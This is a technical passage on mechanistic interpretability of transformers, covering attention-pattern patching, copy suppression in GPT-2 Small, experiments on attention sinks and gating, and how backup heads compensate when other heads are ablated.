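Wu and colleagues' small models receive a list of ten nodes, each with an arrow to its successor, and have to follow eight arrows from a given start. Each model applies its two layers six times. Wu and colleagues then trained a linear map, $J$, that edits the residual stream before a seventh pass so that the same two layers move the answer one node further. $J$ edits each token separately, so the model's attention layers have to look up the next arrow.

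Suppose two runs reach this seventh pass at different nodes and with different arrows.

| | Current node | Relevant arrows | Unpatched answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | C | C → D | D |
| Run 2 | A | A → B and C → E | B |

Let $\alpha_1$ and $V_1$ be the attention pattern and values of one second-layer head in run 1, and $\alpha_2$ and $V_2$ those in run 2. Without patching, the head outputs $\alpha_2V_2$ in run 2. Copying only the pattern from run 1 changes this to $\alpha_1V_2$, while copying the head's whole output from run 1 changes it to $\alpha_1V_1$.

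Run 1's attention pattern points to the position of C's arrow in the input. Both inputs use the same layout, so C's arrow is in the same position in run 2, but in run 2 it leads to E. Patching the pattern should therefore change the answer from B to E. Patching the output should change it to D, because run 1's output already contains what the head read at that position in run 1.

This is a strong test because neither run predicts E on its own, so the patch can't produce E by carrying over run 1's answer. To predict E, the model has to attend where run 1 attended and use the information from run 2 at that location.

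Wu and colleagues also tested Ouro-2.6B, a looped language model they fine-tuned on a similar task in words. The prompt contains ten shuffled sentences about who passes a letter to whom, and the model outputs who has the letter after eight steps. They patched 16 heads in the fourth loop, which is the last.

| Patch from run 1 into run 2 | Expected answer | Small models | Ouro-2.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
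| Attention pattern | E | 77.8% | 71.1% |
| Whole head output | D | 80.9% | 93.8% |

The percentages for the small models are averages over three models, which Wu and colleagues chose because the models' intermediate answers moved forward by one node at some points and two at others. For these models, they counted only pairs for which both unpatched runs identified the current and next nodes correctly. The Ouro results include all 256 pairs, whether or not the unpatched answers were right.

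### What happens when only the values change?

For Ouro, Wu and colleagues also copied run 1's values while keeping run 2's pattern. This completes a two-by-two comparison of patterns and values.

| | Run 2's values | Run 1's values |
|---|---|---|
| Run 2's pattern | B in 252 of 256 cases | B in 221, E in 24, D in none |
| Run 1's pattern | E in 182, B in 37, D in none | D in 240, E in 7, B in 5 |

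Run 1's answer, D, appears only when both the pattern and the values come from run 1. This effect corresponds to the product of the two changes in the expansion of a change in $AV$, so we could not have found it by patching only the pattern or only the values.

The upper right cell does not show that the values matter little. The two stories share seven of their ten transfers, and run 2's pattern usually points to one of those seven, so run 1's values give the same answer, B, as run 2's own. From one of the possible starting positions, run 2 ends on a transfer that differs between the stories, and reading run 1's version of it gives E. This could account for many of the 24 cases in which the value patch produced E. A better test of the values would change the transfer that run 2 looks up.

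The controls show why it is useful to predict a specific answer. Copying patterns from 16 other heads in the same layers left the answer at B in 251 cases. Copying patterns from the wrong loop disrupted the model more. The answer stayed at B in 137 cases and changed to something other than B, D or E in 116, but it was never E. If Wu and colleagues had counted only how often the answer changed, patterns from the wrong loop would have looked like an important route for information.

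### How much of a change in behaviour the pattern carries

The same technique can show how $J$ changes what the model does. Wu and colleagues ran each model on the same input with and without $J$ and swapped only the attention patterns between the two runs. For the small models, they also swapped patterns between runs in which $J$ moved the answer by one node and runs in which another map moved it by two.

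| Run and patched pattern | Outcome measured | Own pattern | Patched pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small models without $J$, patterns with $J$ | Correct one-node answers | 39.2% | 61.6% |
| Small models with $J$, patterns without $J$ | Correct one-node answers | 99.7% | 68.1% |
| One-node run, two-node patterns | Two-node answers | 0.1% | 65.9% |
| Two-node run, one-node patterns | One-node answers | 0.5% | 78.5% |
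| Ouro without $J$, patterns with $J$ | Correct answers | 0% | 96.9% |
| Ouro with $J$, patterns without $J$ | Correct answers | 98.0% | 0% |

In the small models, $J$ raises accuracy by 60.5 points. Adding its second-layer attention patterns to a run without $J$ raises accuracy by 22.4 points, while removing them from a run with $J$ lowers it by 31.6. The patterns account for about 37% or 52% of the gain, depending on the direction of the patch. The rest doesn't have to come from the values, because $J$ also changes the first layer and the residual stream that the later MLP receives.

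The averages also combine quite different models. In one of the three models, patching the attention patterns raised accuracy without $J$ from 68.3% to 93.8%, and patching the pattern of a single head raised it to 89.4%.

The result for Ouro is much clearer. Copying the attention patterns from 16 heads recovers nearly the whole effect of $J$, while copying only the values from those heads recovers none of it. The value control is more informative than in the B, D and E experiment, because both runs use the same text and the expected answer differs from the one the model gives without $J$. In these heads, $J$ seems to work by changing which positions they attend to. Wu and colleagues tested only one fine-tuned version of Ouro, so the effect might be split differently between patterns and values in a separately trained version.

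They also replaced the original run's queries with those from a run on the same graph with a different starting node, leaving the keys and values unchanged. In Ouro, this lowered the number of correct answers from 251 to 2 out of 256. Restoring the original outputs of the 16 selected heads repaired all 249 broken answers, while restoring 16 other heads repaired none. In the small models, restoring the one selected head repaired 74.0% of the broken answers, compared with 0.5% for another head in the same layer.

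Editing the queries alone is thus enough to make the model give the wrong answer, and the effect passes mainly through the selected heads. Restoring those heads' original outputs does not show that they could solve the task by themselves, because those outputs already depend on everything the earlier layers computed in the unedited run.

### When the pattern doesn't fit the rest of the run

A patched or frozen attention pattern still has weights that add up to one, but the model may never combine that pattern with these values and this residual stream when it runs normally.

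In the B, D and E experiment, the patched head reads C's arrow, but the residual stream in run 2 still contains information about A, so the later MLP receives both. This mismatch could explain some of the 37 cases in which Ouro kept B and the 37 in which it gave another answer. Heads outside the selected 16 could also have still supplied run 2's answer. The experiment does not separate these possibilities.

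Pattern-preserving ablation has the same problem, though it is harder to see. Without the previous-token head, the induction head's own queries and keys would no longer make it attend to B, but the saved pattern makes it attend there anyway. The result shows what would happen if attention stayed fixed. It does not predict what the model would do without the previous-token head, because removing that head would also change where the induction head attends.

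Pattern patching also needs inputs with the same layout, because an attention pattern assigns weights to positions regardless of what is at them. If C's arrow is tenth in one input and fourth in the other, copying the pattern makes the head read an unrelated arrow. An answer other than E would then not show whether the pattern carries the choice of node.

Wu and colleagues checked their method by replacing activations with copies from the same run, which left the small models' predictions unchanged. This rules out some coding errors, but it can't show that a pattern from another run is compatible with the state that receives it. Such incompatibility is part of the more general problem of unnatural activations.

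### Separating the two circuits of one head in GPT-2

A researcher can avoid mixed patterns by leaving a head's attention weights unchanged and removing selected parts of what it copies. McDougall and colleagues did this for L10H7, an attention head in GPT-2 Small whose main role they call copy suppression. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that earlier appearance and lowers the word's score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers may predict "love" again, and lowering its score makes "war" more likely.

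They first examined the head's weights. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated what the OV circuit would write if the head attended only to that token. For 84.70% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten whose scores fell most. They then gave the QK circuit a query representing a prediction of one token. In 95.72% of cases, that token's key had the highest score.

The head in the QK result responds more specifically to predictions than it would if it simply matched similar vectors. Simple matching was a possible explanation because GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix to represent input tokens and to score output tokens. But when McDougall and colleagues replaced the prediction in the query with the ordinary representation of the same token, the match was much weaker.

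They next tested how much of the head's behaviour on ordinary web text this mechanism explains, using two ablations that each preserve one part of it:

- The OV ablation keeps only the part of each copied vector that lowers the attended token's score.
- The QK ablation keeps what the head copies from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaces what it copies from the others with an average.

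The baseline for comparison replaced the head's entire direct contribution to the output with its average. KL divergence measured how far the edited model's next-token probabilities were from the original ones. A score of 100% would mean an ablation preserved the head's whole direct effect.

| Ablation | Effect preserved |
|---|---|
| OV only | 81.1% |
| QK only | 95.2% |
| Both | 76.9% |

The OV ablation loses 18.9 points and the QK ablation loses 4.8, which add up to 23.7. The combined ablation loses 23.1, so the interaction is small on this measure. Most of what the copy-suppression account doesn't explain is therefore about what the head writes, and less is about which tokens the effect comes from.

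The percentages make the account look more complete than some other measures would. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the model's output scores, so if 23.1% of the divergence remains, the remaining error in those scores is about 48% as large as the error from removing the head's direct effect altogether. The account did better in the 1% of cases where removing the head had the largest effect, with the combined ablation preserving 88.1%.

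The baseline also covers only the head's direct contribution to the output. According to the path experiments by McDougall and colleagues, most of the head's effect on the model's loss is direct. Up to half of the indirect effect passes through L11H10, a head in the next layer that also suppresses copying.

The QK ablation selects tokens by how strongly the model predicts them, then removes what the head copies from the other tokens. Despite the ablation's name, it doesn't change any queries, keys or attention weights. The 95.2% result shows that nearly all of the head's direct effect comes from strongly predicted tokens, but not that the head attends to them because the model predicts them.

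Editing the queries tests that claim more directly. McDougall and colleagues also reduced the head's queries to the directions that represent predictions of particular tokens, which preserved less of the effect than their main method did. The unedited queries evidently contain other information that helps determine where the head attends.

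## Retraining models with the two roles separated

Masking, zeroing and patching all change a model that has finished training. If zeroing a sink's value makes the model worse, the model may need that value for its task, or it may only have adapted to a vector that was always there. Retraining can help distinguish these cases. A researcher adds a component that can receive attention but contributes nothing to the attention output, trains the model from the start, and checks whether the usual sink on the first token still forms. If it doesn't, and the model predicts text equally well, the sink's value was not needed for predicting text.

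Equal performance matters because sinks also become rarer when training goes badly. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained a series of 7-billion-parameter language models, most of them on 100 billion tokens. Cutting the learning rate to a quarter lowered the share of heads with a sink from 46.0% to 18.6%, but it also raised perplexity from 10.1 to 11.8. A new design with fewer sinks and a higher loss may therefore just have trained less well.

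### A key that can write nothing

Gu and colleagues ran this test on small language models with about 60 million parameters, not counting the word embeddings. They compared an ordinary model with four variants:

- A learnable sink token comes before every training sequence and passes through the whole model, so it has a key and a value in every head. Xiao and colleagues had considered such a token in 2023.
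- Key and value biases give every head one extra key and one extra value, which the model learns directly as parameters.
- A key bias gives every head an extra learned key whose value is fixed at zero.
- A value bias adds a learned vector to every head's output, whatever the attention weights are.

| Variant | Heads with a sink on the added part | Heads with a sink on the first token | Validation loss |
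|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | None added | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| Learnable sink token | 74.12% | 0.00% | 3.72 |
| Key and value biases | 72.76% | 0.04% | 3.72 |
| Key bias, value fixed at zero | 73.34% | 0.00% | 3.72 |
| Value bias only | No key added | 17.53% | 3.73 |

The attention sink moves off the first token whenever the model has an extra key. A loss difference of 0.01 is about a 1% difference in perplexity, which is too small to rank the designs using only one loss figure per design.

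The key bias is the most informative variant. If the extra key receives the weight $a$, the head's output is $(1-a)m$, where $m$ is again the weighted average of the other tokens' values. This is the same output as after value zeroing, but this model was trained without a value for the extra key, so it could learn to do without one. The loss doesn't rise, so a sink that adds nothing to the head's output is sufficient in these models.

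This result also fits Xiao and colleagues' explanation for the collapse of Llama-2, since a key with a value of zero acts only through the softmax denominator. In 2023, Evan Miller proposed an even simpler design, known as softmax-off-by-one, which adds 1 to the denominator. This is equivalent to adding a key with a value of zero and a score of 0 for every query, whereas the key bias has a score that can change with the query.

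The value bias is a control. It gives each head a constant to add to its output but nowhere to put surplus attention, and the first-token sink remains. However, the head adds this constant at full strength for every query, whereas a real sink's value is scaled by its attention weight. The control therefore doesn't test whether a constant that the head can scale would be useful.

Four times as many heads have a sink on the extra key as have one on the first token in the ordinary model, so the key bias does more than replace existing sinks. Heads without a strong sink in the ordinary model may form one when the model provides a key for it. The retrained model's attention pattern is therefore weak evidence of how many heads needed a sink before.

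### Making the extra value longer

An extra key might attract attention because it is easy to learn, whatever its value. Gu and colleagues tested this by fixing the extra value at nonzero vectors of increasing length. They did this for vectors with a single nonzero coordinate and for vectors with all coordinates equal. The table gives the share of heads with a sink.

| Length of the fixed value | Single coordinate: extra key | Single coordinate: first token | Equal coordinates: extra key | Equal coordinates: first token |
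|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.34% | 0.00% | 73.34% | 0.00% |
| 1 | 70.03% | 0.06% | 69.74% | 2.15% |
| 5 | 44.43% | 3.71% | 27.99% | 5.93% |
| 20 | 1.51% | 25.88% | 0.00% | 11.21% |

As the value vector gets longer, the extra key loses its attention and the first token becomes the sink again. The loss stays between 3.71 and 3.73. Gu and colleagues suggest that a long fixed vector is hard for the model to cancel, so it learns a suitable key and value for the first token instead. This is strong evidence that attending to the sink position must add little to the output, because every version had the extra key and only the length of its value differed.

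They also report, without giving figures, that removing the added sink token or biases after training significantly reduces performance. For a key bias with a value of zero, the value contribution $B$ is exactly zero, so any damage from removing the bias would have to come from the renormalisation term $C$. Measuring that damage would give the cleanest available estimate of how renormalisation alone affects a language model.

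### Attention weights without a fixed total

If sinks exist because attention weights must sum to one, they should disappear when the weights can all be small. Gu and colleagues replaced the exponential in the softmax with other functions of the score, with and without dividing the results by their sum. These included the sigmoid, which turns each score into a number between 0 and 1, and ELU plus one, which is also always positive.

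| Function of the score | Weights must sum to one | Heads with a sink on the first token | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (softmax) | Yes | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid | Yes | 30.24% | 3.74 |
| Sigmoid | No | 0.44% | 3.70 |
| ELU plus one | No | 0.80% | 3.69 |

The two sigmoid models differ only in whether their weights must sum to one, and only the model with this constraint has many sinks. Three other designs, which allowed negative weights, also had almost no sinks, but they are weaker evidence because their losses were higher, between 3.85 and 3.99.

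In the models without a fixed total, attention weights are not shares, so Gu and colleagues measured sinks by dividing each weight by the sum of the weights. A head with tiny weights everywhere writes almost nothing, but its calculated shares still sum to one. The measurement therefore shows that no token dominates, but not how often heads write almost nothing, which would require the sum of the original weights.

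The advantage in loss did not carry over to larger models. With 1 billion parameters, the sigmoid model without a fixed total had a loss of 3.10, against 3.07 for softmax, which is about 3% worse in perplexity. Removing the fixed total still reduced the share of heads with a sink, from 45.11% to 2.46%.

### Are very large activations part of the mechanism?

The very large coordinates in the first token's residual stream disappeared in the models with a key bias, with or without a learned value, and in the models whose attention weights did not have to sum to a fixed total. They remained in the models with a learnable sink token, whose keys have to come from a residual stream. This suggests that the large activations help the model make a suitable key, which a key bias supplies directly.

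Sun and colleagues tested whether a sink needs them by changing normalisation, the step that rescales each residual-stream vector before a layer uses it. One version, sandwich normalisation, also rescales each layer's output before adding it to the stream. A second rescales attention's input only for queries and keys. A third, DynamicTanh, limits each coordinate separately, so a large coordinate can't shrink the others.

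| Design | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary normalisation | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich, queries and keys only | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

Sinks are about as common or more common in these models, although the largest activation is 7 to 42 times smaller. But when Sun and colleagues calculated the training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096, the share of heads with a sink fell to 13.0% while the largest activation grew to 38,470, with perplexity unchanged at 10.1. Researchers therefore can't infer a sink from a very large activation, or the reverse.

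Why ordinary models learn both together is a separate question. Chen and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, look for the answer in training, where each weight changes according to the gradient of the loss. The gradient at the sink's value is

$$\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal{L} = \sum_t A_{ts}\,g_t,$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient at the head's output for token t. Every token that attends to the sink adds to this sum. If 1,000 tokens each give it a weight of 0.6, the part of $g_t$ that they share enters 600 times. The normalisation step weakens the gradient passing back through it roughly in proportion to the length of the vector, so a very large activation protects the first token from this concentrated gradient.

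To test the idea, Chen and Yao trained models with about 0.1 and 0.3 billion parameters in which each value is multiplied by a factor that depends on its length:

$$\hat v = \frac{\|v\|^2}{\|v\|^2 + C}\,v.$$

Here $C$ is a positive constant that each head learns, unrelated to the renormalisation term. A value whose squared length is $9C$ keeps nine tenths of its length, while one whose squared length is $C/9$ keeps only a tenth. For the shorter value, the gradient component perpendicular to the value shrinks to 0.10 of its size, and the parallel component shrinks to 0.28 of its size. This modification, called V-scale, mainly affects sinks because their values are usually short. It does not change the formula for the attention weights.

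At both sizes, the sinks remained and became slightly stronger in several layers, while the first token's large activations shrank. Validation loss was slightly lower than for ordinary models. V-scale thus makes a short value vector harder to use without weakening the sinks, which is further evidence that a sink can function while writing very little.

This is weaker evidence for the role of gradients, because the factor also shrinks the value during normal operation. Chen and Yao argue that this hardly matters for a value that was already small, but a small value can have large effects, as it does in the robot-control model π0.5. Applying the factor only to the gradient would separate the two effects.

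Sun and colleagues propose instead that large activations mainly serve to shape queries and keys. They cite as evidence that these activations nearly disappear when normalisation applies only to queries and keys. But this experiment can't decide between the two explanations, because Chen and Yao's account predicts the same result. Without normalisation on the value's input, a large activation would no longer weaken the gradient arriving through the value.

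### Replacing the sink with a gate

An output gate is a learned factor that multiplies attention's output. Qiu and colleagues proposed gated attention for language models in 2025, and Sun and colleagues used variants of it to find out what kind of control a sink provides. Some of their gates depend on the token's current residual-stream vector, while others are fixed after training. Depending on the variant, the model has a separate gate for each coordinate, one for each head, or a single gate for all heads. The table shows the share of heads with a sink, which was 46.0% without gates.

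| Gate | One per coordinate | One per head | One for all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on the current vector | 4.5% | 6.4% | 31.2% |
| Fixed after training | 42.2% | 41.3% | 44.3% |

All six models had a perplexity between 10.0 and 10.2, close to the ordinary model's 10.1. Sinks remained in 41.1% of heads when the gates depended only on a token's position, and in 31.1% when they depended only on its original embedding.

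We would expect these differences if a null sink acts as a gate of size $1-a$, since $a$ depends on the query. A gate can replace the sink only if it can vary with the query, which a fixed gate can't do, and can quiet one head while another writes, which a single gate can't do. The designs differ only in these respects and perform about equally well, so comparing them supports the view of sinks as gates better than testing one gated model could.

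Sun and colleagues base their measure of sinks on that of Gu and colleagues, who mainly count sinks on the first token. If Sun and colleagues counted only these, their table would omit any sinks that formed on other tokens in the gated models. Results from a vision transformer are a reason to take this possibility seriously.

### Gates that create another kind of sink

Fesser and colleagues trained four versions of a large vision transformer for 50 epochs with LeJEPA, a method that needs no image labels. They counted null and broadcast sinks using the value norms and output ranks described earlier.

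Gating reduced null sinks from 0.25 to 0.00 per image, as the results in language models would suggest. But broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80 per image, so the gated model had about eleven times as many sinks in total. Fesser and colleagues interpret this as a reorganisation in which the gate takes over switching heads off and attention carries more of the information that many tokens share.

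The gate complicates that interpretation because it can shrink what a head reads from a sink with a large value vector. Unless the value and the update are measured after the gate, some of the 3.80 sinks may count as broadcast sinks but have little effect on the residual stream.

They also gave the model a separate route for shared information, called a global pathway. In each layer, it works as follows.

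1. The pathway calculates one weighted average over all tokens, with weights that don't depend on any query.
2. Each token has its own gate, which determines how strongly it receives this average.
3. The layer adds the result to the token's residual stream alongside the attention output.

No token position holds the average, so no token has to become a sink to distribute it. To make the model use the pathway, Fesser and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss, roughly equal to the fraction of the attention update's squared size that all tokens have in common. This fraction is 1 when attention adds the same vector to every token and 0 when the updates average to zero.

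The pathway with the penalty lowered broadcast sinks from 0.09 to 0.04 per image. Combined with gating, it lowered them from 3.80 to 0.53, while null sinks stayed rare at 0.03. The next table shows how useful the models' features were to simple linear classifiers. The ImageNet score is the share of images that the classifier labelled correctly. In the other two tests, the classifier outlines objects and regions, and the score is the overlap with the correct outlines, from 0 to 1.

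| Model | ImageNet | ADE20K | VOC12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.2% | 0.212 | 0.601 |
| Gating | 61.0% | 0.216 | 0.595 |
| Global pathway with penalty | 54.9% | 0.181 | 0.527 |
| Gating and global pathway with penalty | 60.6% | 0.217 | 0.610 |

The model with the fewest broadcast sinks has the lowest score on every test, so having fewer sinks does not guarantee better features. The two changes also interact strongly. On VOC12, gating alone lowers the score by 0.006 and the penalised pathway alone lowers it by 0.074, but together they raise it by 0.009. The interaction is 0.089, larger than either separate effect.

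The experiment doesn't explain this interaction, because every version with a pathway also has the penalty. Either could cause the damage seen without gating. Training a vision transformer with the pathway but no penalty would help separate their effects.

### Repeating the interventions after retraining

The vision results illustrate the main objection to evidence from retraining, which is that a retrained model may move a computation to another part instead of doing without it. If a sink disappears and performance doesn't drop, the replacement was sufficient for the task. The original model could still have used its sink for something that the new model does elsewhere.

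A researcher can narrow this gap by running the usual inference-time edits on the retrained model. Fesser and colleagues did so on their artificial broadcast task, comparing three designs over five random seeds.

Adding the global pathway without the penalty changed little. The most attended token in the second layer still received 91% of the attention, as in the model without a pathway. With the penalty, the most attended token's share fell to 6% in both layers, while the task error was almost the same (0.144 versus 0.140).

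They then edited the model trained with the penalty. Ablating attention had little effect on the output, but removing the pathway's average eliminated the shared update. When they inserted the average from another example, the output changed in nearly the direction the other source would require (cosine similarity 0.89). This replacement is the most useful of the three edits because it shows that the pathway is not only necessary but also carries the source's content.

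When the model was trained with the alternative pathway but without the penalty, it kept using the attention sink, even though it could have solved the task through the pathway. A sink that survives when a replacement is available may therefore still be replaceable, so its survival is weaker evidence on that question than its disappearance would be.

These edits establish where the new model performs the computation, which rules out a hidden shift back to attention. Finding where an existing pretrained model performs it still requires editing that model. If both sets of edits gave the same answer, the evidence would be stronger than from either set alone.

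### Separate inputs for matching and content

The designs so far separate the attention that a single position takes up from the value it writes. Another design computes every token's keys from different information than its values, whereas an ordinary transformer computes both from the same residual-stream vector.

Wang (2026), in *Role-Decoupled Attention Residuals*, tests whether this sharing has a cost. The starting point is Block Attention Residuals, which, like the architecture that Javadov ablated, gives each layer a weighted mix of earlier representations. Normally one mix supplies queries, keys and values. Wang keeps one mix for queries and keys and learns another for values:

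$$h^{QK} = \sum_i \alpha_i^{QK} s_i, \qquad h^{V} = \sum_i \alpha_i^{V} s_i,$$

where the $s_i$ are the same earlier representations in both sums. The change adds one learned vector per layer, less than 0.01% of the parameters. If the two mixes are equal, the model is identical to the original.

Wang trained both versions on 2 billion tokens, with five random seeds chosen in advance at each of two model sizes. Paired runs started from the same weights and read the data in the same order. Separate mixes lowered the loss in all ten pairs, by an average of 0.0301 at 120 million parameters (95% interval 0.0263 to 0.0339) and 0.0247 at 343 million (0.0098 to 0.0396). Perplexity fell by 2.97% and 2.43%, respectively.

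Three controls test whether the extra parameters or calculations could explain the gain. The tied control forces the two mixes to be equal. The averaged control calculates both mixes but uses their average for queries, keys and values. The frozen control keeps the value mix uniform instead of training it. The table gives the loss after 0.5 billion tokens.

| Model | 120 million parameters | 343 million parameters |
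|---|---|---|
| Original, one mix | 3.5416 | 3.4175 |
| Separate mixes | 3.4994 | 3.3787 |
| Tied | 3.5413 | Not completed |
| Averaged | 3.5410 | 3.4177 |
| Frozen value mix | 3.5393 | 3.4175 |

None of the controls comes close to matching the gain from separate mixes, so neither the extra vector nor the extra calculation seems sufficient to explain it. The mixes also remained different after the full 2 billion tokens of training. But the controls use only one random seed, and the result for separate mixes in the smaller model comes from a separate run, so the evidence for what causes the gain is much weaker than the evidence for the gain itself.

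The controls also omit a model that learns one mix for queries and another for keys and values together. If this split helped just as much, the benefit would come from having a second learned mix, not from separating matching from content.

The advantage also shrinks during training. At 120 million parameters it fell from 0.0645 after 0.25 billion tokens to 0.0301 after 2 billion, and at 343 million from 0.0664 to 0.0247. Longer training could reduce it further, if the shared version learns to put both kinds of information into one mix. Four of the five larger models with separate mixes ran on a different software implementation from the shared models they were paired with, which may have affected the comparison slightly.

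## When several heads share a job

Several components can also produce the same effect, and ablating any one of them may then change almost nothing. For example, the three name-copying heads of GPT-2 Small supply most of the answer in the intact model, but ablating them hardly reduces the model's performance because backup heads take over.

### Direct and total effects

Suppose head P writes to the output, and a later head B reads what P wrote before writing to the output itself.

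```
head P ──────────────────► output
   │                         ▲
   └────► later head B ──────┘
```

The direct effect of ablating P is the change that reaches the output along the upper arrow, with B's output held at its original value. The total effect also includes B's response. An ordinary ablation measures the total effect, while path patching can isolate the direct one. If B responds by doing what P did, the total effect can be close to zero even when the direct effect is large.

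In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured both in GPT-2 Small. Their prompts have the form "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". The outcome is the margin, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". They used the head roles that Kevin Wang and colleagues identified in 2023, and calculated how much each group of heads directly adds to the margin.

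| | Intact model | Three name movers set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Three name-mover heads | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Margin of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 |

MLPs and the original token vectors supply the rest of the margin. Removing the name movers takes away a direct contribution of 2.52, but the margin falls by only 0.28.

Gong and colleagues emphasise the backup heads, whose contribution rises by about 1.1. The other 133 heads add slightly more to the recovery, about 1.2. They include L10H7, the copy-suppression head, which probably has less of a prediction to suppress with the name movers gone.

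### How the model makes up for a loss

In self-repair, later components make up for part of an ablated component's effect. McGrath and colleagues described it in 2023 as the Hydra effect, and Rushing and Nanda studied its mechanisms in 2024. It can happen through backup heads or through what Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure, in which components that normally cancel part of a prediction cancel less of it.

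Backup heads respond more strongly as the name movers' outputs shrink. When Gong and colleagues reduced the name movers' outputs by 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, the backups' outputs grew by about 4%, 8%, 11% and 15%, while those of random heads grew by less than 1%. To test whether this growth matters, they removed the name movers and froze the eight backups at their original outputs. The margin fell by a further 0.57.

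Layer normalisation can change what the remaining components contribute after a removal, even if no head changes its output. It subtracts the residual stream's mean and divides by its standard deviation before each layer reads the stream, and again before the model calculates its output scores. For a simplified example that ignores the mean and divides by the vector's length, suppose one component writes (3, 0) and another writes (0, 4). Their sum has length 5, so the first component contributes 0.6 after the division. Without the second component, the length is 3 and the first contributes 1.0, although it has written the same vector. Removing a component therefore rescales everything that remains, as with the softmax denominator, but here the rest can also shrink if the removed vector opposed the others.

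The rises in direct contribution in the table above include this rescaling, because each column uses the divisor from its own run. Gong and colleagues tested how much the rescaling matters by repeating their ablations with every divisor fixed at its original value. Ablating the name movers makes the output depend more on each backup, and 81% of this increase remained when the divisors were fixed, so rescaling explains only about a fifth of it in this circuit.

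### Two heads in numbers

Consider two heads, A and B, and a task on which the model scores 1 when both are active and 0 when neither is. In a redundant pair, either head is enough. In a cooperating pair, the task needs both. In an independent pair, each head adds half.

| | Redundant | Cooperating | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with only A active | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Score with only B active | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
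| Cost of ablating A from the full model | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cost of ablating B from the full model | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cost of ablating both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each head | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Separate ablations miss the redundant pair because removing either head alone doesn't reduce performance, even though removing both eliminates it. They also count the cooperating pair twice, because removing either head reduces performance by 1, so the separate drops add up to 2 when the most the model's performance can drop is 1.

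The pairwise interaction measures this discrepancy. If $E$ is the cost of an ablation, it is

$$I_{AB} = E_{AB} - E_A - E_B.$$

A positive interaction here means redundancy. Many papers instead measure the gain from adding heads, which reverses the sign, so a positive interaction means cooperation. The two-by-two design within one head uses the same subtraction, with the attention share and the value in place of the two heads.

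The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, gives each head a single share of the credit. It averages what a head adds over every order in which a researcher could switch the heads on. For $n$ heads, where $v(T)$ is the score with only the heads in $T$ active, the value of head $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\big].$$

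With two heads, A's Shapley value is half of what A adds alone plus half of what it adds once B is active. The redundant pair gives ½ × 1 + ½ × 0, and the cooperating pair gives ½ × 0 + ½ × 1. Shapley values always add up to the total, unlike the effects of single ablations. But here they are 0.5 in all three cases, so although they divide credit fairly, they are poor predictors of what an ablation will do.

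### Joint ablation in GPT-2 Small

Gong and colleagues found strong redundancy between the name movers and their backups. The table gives the fall in the margin of 2.57.

| Heads set to zero | Sum of the separate costs | Cost of removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Within each group, removing the heads together lowers the margin by roughly the sum of their individual effects. Removing both groups lowers it by 0.72 more than the sum of the two group effects, so the redundancy lies between the groups. A researcher who tested only the name movers, singly or together, would miss it. About half the margin remains after all eleven heads are removed, so the documented backups are not the only components that can compensate.

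These backups were already known. To find unknown ones, Gong and colleagues propose conditional co-ablation, which starts from a set of primary heads that the researcher supplies:

1. Run the intact model and record its score for every possible next token.
2. Ablate one candidate head alone and record how the scores change.
3. Ablate all the primary heads together and record the scores as a new reference.
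4. Ablate the candidate as well and record the change from that reference.
5. Subtract the size of the change in step 2 from the size of the change in step 4, and rank the candidates by the result.

The size of a change in the token scores is its variance across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. It is therefore zero if all scores shift equally, which would leave the predictions unchanged. If heads A and B are redundant and A is the primary head, ablating B has no effect while A is intact but has the full effect once A is ablated. If they cooperate, ablating B has less effect once A is ablated, because the task has already failed.

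The test used 96 prompts and ranked the 141 heads outside the primary set. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen documented backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is chance level.

| Heads ranked by | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head alone | 0.603 |
| Effect once the name movers are gone | 0.758 |
| Difference between the two | 0.941 |
| Ratio of the two | 0.984 |

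Comparing the two states clearly helps, but the result also depends on removing the right heads. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and change to the output. When they used these as the primary sets, the AUC averaged about 0.40.

Despite an AUC of 0.941, the ranking places only four of the eight documented backups in its top eight heads. Removing those top eight along with the name movers gave margins that differed by 0.99 on average from the result of removing the documented backups. For random heads the difference was 1.24, which is not much worse. But the top eight do matter for self-repair. Freezing them at their original outputs after removing the name movers lowered the margin by 0.90, more than freezing the documented backups did, so the list of documented backups may be incomplete.

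Evidence from other circuits is weaker. Across 12 tests on four kinds of primary heads, the average rank correlation between a head's score and the repair it carried was 0.12 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.20).

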